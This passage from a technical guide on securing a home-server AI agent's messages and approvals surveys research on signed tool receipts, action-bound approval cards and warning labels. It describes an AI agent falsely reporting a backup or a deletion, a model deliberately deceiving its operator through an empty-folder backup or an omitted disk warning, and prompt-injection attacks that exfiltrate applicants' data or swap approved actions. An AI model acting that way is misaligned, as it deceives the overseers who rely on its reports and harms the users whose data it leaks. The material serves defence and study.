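The few attacks that got past CaMeL all relied on losing the record of where text came from as it passed between agents. Separate sessions have the same weakness. In one demonstration, an agent read a database that contained an attacker's instruction. A coordinating agent had the results summarized and put the summary into its request to a third agent, which sends notifications. The third agent treated the whole request as trusted and emailed job applicants' details to the attacker, even though all three agents were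 using CaMeL.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data in separate fields and keeping the source labels attached to the data. No attack then succeeded, and the average success rate on AssetOpsBench fell by a further 3.2 points. On the home server, an inbox session that passes a summary to another session would need to pass the tag *e* with it. Otherwise, the second session could send M4 without that tag in its record.

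### False reports without an attacker

Suppose the operator asks the agent to run the backup again, and the agent replies "The backup succeeded" although the backup never ran. Nobody has attacked the server, so the source tags can be trusted, and the signature is valid. The agent Ash made a similar mistake when it reported deleting a secret email that was still in the mailbox.

The operator can test such a claim against a receipt, a signed record showing that a particular tool call ran and what it returned. Kodathala's aiAuthZ uses "receipt" differently, for a record that a user's message passed its checks.

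Maxwell (2026), in *Epistemic Guard*, presents open-source software that compares an agent's claims with receipts:

1. A separate program passes each call from the agent to its tools. This program holds the signing key for the receipts and doesn't share it with the agent or the tools.
2. It signs a receipt for each call with the tool's name, the arguments, a hash of the result and the time. The receipt also records whether the call ran and whether it succeeded.
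3. It adds the receipt to a log in which every entry is linked to the earlier ones, so that anyone checking the log can detect a later edit.
4. After the model writes a reply, a small language model on the same computer looks for claims that the agent has completed an action.
5. For each claim, the software looks for a receipt from a successful call of the right kind. If the claim names a file or an address, the receipt has to match that too. If nothing matches, the software rejects the reply and can ask the model to try again.

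The claim "The backup succeeded" would fare differently depending on what happened:

| What happened | What the receipts show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never called the backup tool | No receipt | The software rejects the claim |
| The tool refused the call because of a wrong argument | The call did not run | The software rejects the claim |
| The tool crashed halfway through | The call ran and failed | The software rejects the claim |
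| The backup ran and reported success | The call ran and succeeded | The claim passes |
| The tool reported success but copied an empty folder | The call ran and succeeded | The claim passes, although the family has no backup |

Maxwell acknowledges the limit shown in the last row: a receipt records what a tool returned, so a faulty or malicious tool can produce a validly signed false receipt. The method also works only if every tool call goes through the program that signs receipts. An agent with ordinary shell access could start the backup script directly, and the software would then reject a true report of the backup because it had no receipt.

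#### No signing key for the model's prose

Epistemic Guard recognizes seven sources of information and has separate signing keys for five of them, including the user's own statements and verified tool results. It has no key for the model's prose or for untrusted text that a tool returns. The agent's long-term memory accepts only signed entries, so the model can't turn "The backup succeeded" into a stored fact just by writing it. In a test, the software blocked all 100 unauthorized entries, half of them model prose and half signed with forged keys.

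On the home server, by contrast, the reasoning process signs the model's prose. The two designs are compatible because their signatures mean different things. The home server's signature on "The backup succeeded" identifies the process that sent the sentence, and an operator would be wrong to take it as confirmation that the backup exists. An Epistemic Guard signature on a receipt shows what the backup tool returned.

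#### How well the claim check works

Maxwell tested the claim check on 250 recorded replies, 122 of which contained an unsupported claim. The check classified 93.2% of the replies correctly. It missed four of the 122 and wrongly rejected 13 of the other 128. When Maxwell removed the receipts and left only the search for claims, accuracy fell to 84.8%.

The results were worse on 60 live conversations in which agents used real tool programs and some calls failed. The software caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims (96.15%) but rejected 13 of 34 acceptable replies (38.24%). Its overall accuracy was 76.67%. A general-purpose language model with 12 billion parameters scored 80% on the same conversations when Maxwell used it as a judge. The difference was not statistically significant.

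Six of the 13 false alarms involved tools with names the software didn't recognize. The other seven were honest reports of failed attempts, which the software split at the comma and misread as claims of success. This is a serious weakness for an agent that reports on backups, because the software might reject a message the family needs, such as "I tried to run the backup, but the disk wasn't mounted".

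Maxwell accepts more false alarms to miss fewer false claims, since a false alarm only makes the model rewrite its reply. False alarms would do more harm if the gateway held rejected messages instead, because at the rate in the live test it would hold about four of every ten honest reports. Maxwell chose many of the situations in that test to include failures, so the rate on ordinary days could be lower.

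Maxwell is the paper's only author and wrote the software. The labels for the 250 replies came from Maxwell or from language models whose answers Maxwell reviewed, with no independent labelers. For the live conversations, Maxwell assigned labels from the recorded tool results before running the test, which left less room for judgment. Maxwell tightened some matching rules after finalizing the set of 250, although this lowered the score slightly, from 94.4%. An independent test on the operator's own tools would be a better guide than either figure.

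### When the model deceives on purpose

A model might also deliberately mislead its operator, as agents in AISI's tests misled strangers, and still pass all of these checks. For example, if the operator asks for proof that the backup works, the model could run the backup tool on an empty folder and accurately report that the tool finished without errors at 03:04. The signature would be valid, the source tags would all be trusted, and the receipt would match the claim.

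Omissions are even harder to detect. If the model reads a warning that the external disk is failing and writes only "The backup finished", the message contains no false claim for the software to check against a receipt.

In these cases, the signature still lets the operator show, months later, that the reasoning process sent that sentence at that time. If a program outside the agent's control also recorded the tool calls, the operator can find the empty folder in the arguments or the disk warning in an earlier result. The operator might not be able to tell from the records whether the model was deceptive or mistaken, but either would justify taking away the agent's access to the backups or replacing the model.

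This kind of accountability works only after the fact, and only if somebody checks. To find out whether the backup works, the operator needs evidence the agent didn't select or describe. A script that runs under its own account, and that the agent can't edit, could restore a few randomly chosen files from the storage provider every week and compare them with the originals.

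## What the operator sees and how requests are confirmed

The gateway may determine that the reasoning process signed a message and that the model had just read a stranger's email, but the operator can use that information only if it reaches their phone unaltered. An attacker who can't forge a signature on M3 could still try to change how the result of the signature check is displayed to the operator.

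### Where to check a message

The signature check and the program that displays its result both have to run somewhere that the agent and its tools can't alter. If the agent runtime checked signatures itself and added the word "Verified" to every message that passed, code running under the runtime's account could add the same word to M3.

| Where the check runs | What an attacker must control to show a false result | What the operator needs |
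|---|---|---|
| The agent runtime | The runtime's account | Nothing extra |
| The gateway | The gateway's account or the whole home server, or a second machine if the gateway runs there | A separate account or machine |
| The operator's phone | The phone, or a writer's private key | An app that can check signatures |

To let the operator check a message on their phone, the gateway forwards the envelope, text and signature to an app, which repeats the signature check described earlier. The operator copies the writers' public keys to the phone while setting up the server, for example by scanning a code on the server's screen. If the app fetched the keys from the gateway each time, an attacker who had taken over the gateway could supply different ones.

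Telegram can't do this, because it displays whatever text a bot posts and doesn't check the envelope. A family that keeps using Telegram has to rely on the gateway's check. A custom app would also have to build M2's sentence itself, because the backup script signs only the time and the reason.

Checking on the phone protects the operator if an attacker takes over the gateway or the chat service. It doesn't help if the attacker has administrator rights on the home server and the private keys are stored there as ordinary files, because the attacker can then sign M3 with a real key. For one family, a gateway on a separate small computer is probably enough.

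### A label that the writer can't imitate

The gateway has to show its label in a part of the screen that the message body can't fill, because a writer can copy any label into the message text.

A custom app can reserve a fixed header for the label. In Telegram, the bot's account name can serve as the label instead. The gateway holds the tokens for three bots, called "Home agent", "Backup script" and "Gateway", and sends each message through the bot that matches the writer it has identified. This works only if no other program can read the tokens and the gateway ignores any bot named in the message. The account name also appears on a locked phone, where a label at the end of a long message would not.

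An attacker may also use invisible characters to move the real content out of view. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, tested a feature of the Model Context Protocol that lets a tool's server ask the user a question. A 521-character message containing 400 blank Braille characters reached the user's program unchanged. So did text that imitated trusted labels while the tool paid a different account. According to their review of its code, OpenClaw's window for approving commands handles this better because it shows invisible characters and limits the text's length. The home server's gateway can do the same with every message body.

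Names and pictures can mislead people too. Hu and Wang (*Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks*, 2018) sent forged emails to their own accounts at 35 email providers, and 33 delivered them under some conditions. When the forged address belonged to a known contact or another user of the same provider, 25 providers automatically displayed that person's photo, name card or earlier emails. An app for agent messages should choose the name and picture it displays based on the key that verified the message, not on anything in the message.

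The label should name the writer and avoid green check marks or words like "verified". M4 has a valid signature, so it would get the check mark too, and the operator might conclude from it that the request is safe.

With the rules described so far, the phone would display the four messages like this:

| Message | Name outside the body | Text in the body |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | Home agent | The agent's question about the duplicate photos |
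| M2 | Backup script | "Backup failed at 03:00. External disk not mounted." |
| M3 | Gateway | "The gateway is holding an unsigned message that arrived at 02:14. Review it on the server." |
| M4 | Gateway | "The agent has a message based on an outside email. Review it on the server." |

The gateway's review page lists M3 under the heading "Writer unknown, no valid signature" and M4 under "Home agent, based on an email from an unknown sender". It shows both links as plain text that the operator can't click.

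### Experiments with warnings in email

Research on email warnings offers some evidence, though only by analogy, about how people might respond to these labels. An operator has more reason to trust a message from their own agent than an employee has to trust an email from a stranger.

*Phishing in Organizations* (2021) describes a trial with 14,733 employees of one company. Over 15 months, the company sent each of them eight simulated phishing emails. It randomly assigned each employee to see no warning, a short warning that the email looked suspicious, or a detailed one that also gave reasons, such as a mismatch between the sender's name and address.

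| Warning | Clicks | Dangerous actions, such as entering a password |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,964 | 2,994 |
| Short | 1,427 | 998 |
| Detailed | 1,289 | 893 |

Each group received roughly 39,000 emails, so employees clicked in about 10% of the emails without a warning and in between 3% and 4% of those with one. The difference between the short and detailed warnings was not statistically significant, which suggests that a label on an agent's message can be brief.

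But the company put these warnings only on its simulated phishing emails, so some employees may have learned that a warning meant the email was part of an exercise. An operator would see labels on legitimate messages every day, so the effect could be much smaller.

Hu and Wang also ran experiments with 913 people, some of whom judged emails in a role-playing exercise while others received a realistic phishing email without expecting it. Visual warnings about unverified senders reduced risky actions in both settings, but less when the email was unexpected. M3 would also arrive while the operator was busy with something else. Only four of the 35 providers showed their warnings consistently in their mobile apps, so a warning designed for a computer screen may not appear on a phone.

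*Oh, sh\*t! I actually opened the document!* (2024) reports a study of people reading email in virtual reality headsets. About 75% of participants who saw a warning said they would leave the email alone, compared with 20% of those who saw no warning. Participants found the general spam warning uninformative, but those who saw a specific warning, such as one about a blocked sender, used it to decide what to do.

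### Warnings about a person's own agent

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) studied a situation closer to M4, in which an attacker has influenced an agent that the person is already using. The 303 participants, recruited online, each did three tasks with an agent, such as answering email or choosing a job candidate. All nine tasks in the study contained a hidden attack. In the email task, a malicious message made the agent send out private information and then delete the evidence.

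Each participant saw one of three kinds of warning. Afterward, the researchers asked whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual, and counted "unsure" as noticing:

| Warning | Share who noticed something |
|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder with every reply | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the task when the output was suspicious | 25.0% |

Most people noticed nothing wrong even with the interrupting alert, which is a reason for the gateway to hold M4 instead of delivering it with a warning.

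The alert helped most when the output was easy to check. In the web search task, 50% of people noticed something with the alert, compared with 9.8% with the notice at the start. In the email task, the figure rose only from 9.3% to 15%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how much effort checking takes. This suggests that a warning should come with a quick way to check whether the message is true.

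Warnings sometimes backfired. Among participants who missed the attack, those who saw reminders or alerts often reported trusting the agent more. One took the alerts as a sign that the system was protecting them. People with advanced computing experience noticed the attack slightly less often than others under all three kinds of warning.

The percentages warrant some caution. The paper's methods section describes three groups of about 100 people, but its results list groups of 183, 60 and 60 without explaining the difference. The study also had no attack-free tasks, so it can't show how often the alerts would have made people suspicious of an honest agent.

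### Habituation and too many labels

People pay less attention to a warning after they have seen it many times without anything going wrong. Psychologists call this habituation.

Suppose the home server's agent sends ten messages a day and, because of label creep, eight of them have the label "based on an outside email". The operator would see this label 2,920 times in a year. If one of those messages were M4, the operator would have little reason to treat it differently from the other 2,919.

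A neutral name such as "Backup script" can appear on every message, because it identifies the writer and requires no action from the operator. The gateway should show warnings only on messages that could harm the operator if they are false, such as requests for a password, a payment, an approval or the removal of a safeguard. Separate sessions for email and other work reduce the number of warnings further.

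Frequent requests for approval can cause the same problem. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an operator who becomes more likely to approve with each request in a session of ten tasks. In their main setting, attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions when the system never asked for approval, 35% when it asked about everything, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. The researchers chose how quickly the simulated operator tired, and the ranking of the policies changed with that choice. The result therefore shows that asking less often can be safer, but not how often to ask.

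An attacker can also tire the operator on purpose by sending many requests until the operator approves one. In the simulation, this always worked without limits on requests, and it still worked 45% to 60% of the time with them. Kodathala and colleagues were able to test seven agent runtimes for such limits, and none limited the number of requests within a run. In five of them, a single reply from the model could create 20 requests.

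### Approving one exact action

Even when a message's sender is authentic, the operator may be unsure what they are agreeing to. In M1, the agent asks whether to delete duplicate photos. The reply "Delete them" doesn't identify any files. New photos may have arrived since the agent asked, or a misled model may treat the reply as permission to delete the whole folder.

The gateway should instead show the operator the exact action:

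```
Action:     delete 3,180 files (40.2 GB)
Folder:     /family/photos
File list:  tap to view
Expires:    18:00 today
```

The approval covers a hash of the action and its file list, so the gateway blocks the entire deletion if the agent adds a photo to the list afterwards.

Kodathala and colleagues built a system called ASU that works this way. It adds a person's approval to the earlier aiAuthZ design:

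1. The agent sends a tool call to a gateway on another machine.
2. The gateway turns the call into a standard description, Δ, that includes the tool, all its arguments and the targets. It computes the hash *h* = SHA-256(RFC8785(Δ)).
3. If the policy requires approval, the gateway stores Δ and gives the agent only an identifier for the request.
4. The operator opens a page from the gateway on their phone. The page shows a card that the gateway has built from Δ. Any explanation from the agent appears in a separate box marked as untrusted.
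5. If the operator approves, the phone signs a challenge that includes *h*, the request's identifier and a random number. It uses a passkey, a private key that works only after the owner unlocks it, for example with a fingerprint.
6. The gateway verifies the signature and carries out the stored action once.

As in Maloyan and Namiot's proposal, an approval covers only the action it was given for and can be used only once. This design adds the card, which prevents the agent from describing one action while requesting another.

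In one test, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent secretly adds another recipient. The agent's description mentions only the boss, but the gateway's card lists both recipients. All 15 language models acting as approvers accepted the request when they saw the description and refused it when they saw the card.

The study used no human approvers. This table gives the main results for scripts and language models:

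| Approver and measure | Agent's description | Card built from the action |
|---|---|---|
| A script that compares what it sees with the task: attacks that succeeded | 54% | 3% |
| A script that believes the agent's text: attacks that succeeded | 54% | 54%, or 5% without the agent's text |
| 15 language models: attacks they refused | 30% | 98% |
| 15 language models: harmless requests they refused | 0% | 16% |

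The scripts judged 609 combinations of tasks and attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark, in which the agent gave false descriptions. The language models judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that the researchers wrote. Most refusals of harmless requests occurred because the test messages contained placeholder text. Without it, the refusal rate would have been about 2%.

One script treats the agent's text as true, and the card protected it only when the agent's explanation was absent. A person in a hurry might also read the agent's friendly explanation and skip the list of recipients, so the home server should leave the explanation off the card.

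Many agent runtimes don't yet tie an approval to an exact action. Kodathala and colleagues could test this in eight approval mechanisms, and in four of them someone could change an action after it was approved. LangGraph and Agno, for example, ran whatever arguments were in the saved task when it resumed.

#### The Verifiable Action Card

In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to agents that operate a web browser. In one of their attacks, a page has a button labeled "Save draft" that sends a bank transfer. An ordinary confirmation repeats the button's label, but their card takes the recipient and amount from the form that the browser is about to submit.

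The card appears in the browser's own window frame, which the page can't change, and "Deny" is the default choice. Just before the browser submits the form, the software checks the recipient and amount again. This prevents a page from showing the right recipient during approval and then successfully swapping in another.

The researchers compared four conditions in 293 trials with five models:

| Condition | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
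|---|---|---|
| No confirmation | 78% | 80% |
| Confirmation based on the button's label | 72% | 77% |
| The card | 0% | 78% |
| The card, without marking page text as untrusted for the model | 0% | 77% |

Here too, a script stood in for the human. With the ordinary confirmation, the script refused an action only if the label contained an alarming word that didn't fit the task. With the card, it refused every action that the software had marked as high risk. The 0% therefore shows that the software detected all the attacks the agents attempted, not that people would refuse them. The card also asked for confirmation in nearly every ordinary task, so people could stop paying attention to it.

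#### Approval on a separate device

Kodathala and colleagues found almost no difference between approving actions on a phone and approving them through a trusted window on the agent's own machine. The results matched in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons, and the other three differed because only the phone version let the operator approve similar actions in advance. But they never let the attacker change the window, so they didn't test whether a phone protects against that, which is the main reason to use one.

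*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the agent fully controls the computer the person uses, and that an honest service elsewhere carries out approved actions. It defines two guarantees: the service accepts an honest person's approval, and no attacker can make it accept an approval the person didn't give. The paper proves that no protocol can provide both without a trusted entity outside the agent's control, such as a suitable phone. The guarantees don't cover whether the person reads the request before approving it.

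### Confirming a request by a separate route

An approval card covers only actions that pass through the gateway, and M3 and M4 are requests for the operator to act. If the operator types a password into an attacker's website, the gateway has no action to block, so the operator has to check the request without relying on anything supplied in the message.

The operator can prepare by saving the storage provider's real address on the phone when opening the account. When a message then asks for a password, code, payment or approval, the operator follows these steps:

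1. Don't use any link, phone number, QR code or sign-in code from the message, and don't reply to it.
2. On the phone, open the provider's app or the saved address and sign in there.
3. Look for the problem that the message describes, such as a notice that the backup program has lost access.
4. If the account shows the problem, fix it there. Enter any new password for the backup program directly on the server, not in the chat.
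5. If the account shows no problem, treat the request as false and keep the message as evidence.
6. Open the gateway's log to find out who wrote the message and what the model had read.

Asking the agent whether the request is real doesn't confirm it by a separate route. Kodathala and colleagues describe a case from the *Agents of Chaos* experiment where two agents rightly distrusted an email supposedly from their owner. The agents then tried to verify it by messaging the owner's Discord account, which the attacker might also have controlled.

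Step 1 includes sign-in codes because entering an attacker's code, even on a genuine website, can give the attacker access to the account, as in the campaign Huntress investigated.

The steps lead to different findings for M3 and M4. For both, the provider's site shows no request for a new sign-in, so the operator learns that the message is false but not how it was written. The log then shows that M3 was an unsigned file, so hostile code may be running on the server. The operator should disconnect the server and replace its credentials from another device.

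For M4, the log shows a valid signature and an email from an unknown sender. There may have been no break-in, but the operator should find the email, remove anything the agent stored from it, and check for scheduled jobs the agent created afterward.

The procedure also works when the attacker leaves out the link. If the agent writes "Please check that the storage account still accepts your password", the operator opens the saved address and the attacker gains nothing. If the provider really needs a new sign-in, the operator completes it there.

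#### Time and failures

Checking the provider's site might take two minutes and reading the log another three. That adds up to an hour a year if the agent sends one request a month, but 25 minutes a day if it sends five requests daily, and most people would then soon start skipping steps. An operator who gets that many requests should change the agent's setup so that it needs fewer sign-ins. A genuine request that arrives while the operator is traveling may also have to wait, and the family could miss a night's backup.

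Before asking for a password, an attacker can try to change the separate route that the operator uses to confirm requests. The attacker might send a message claiming that the provider has moved to a new web address. If the operator saves that address, every later check leads to the attacker's site. The operator should therefore confirm a new address through the old one before saving it. For the same reason, the saved address shouldn't be in a file that the agent can edit, and the operator shouldn't do the check in a browser on the home server.

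Some requests can't be checked against an outside record. No provider can confirm that the photo folder contains 40 GB of duplicates, so for M1 the operator has to rely on the file list and perhaps open a few of the photos. If an attacker has already taken over the storage account, its website may also show false information.

The procedure gives no protection if the operator follows the link before remembering to use the procedure. In *Phishing in Organizations*, only 6% of employees who performed the dangerous action and saw no training page afterward reported the email immediately. An operator who realizes the mistake should use the saved address to change the password, then sign out all other sessions and remove any unfamiliar devices, because an attacker may still have access after a password change.
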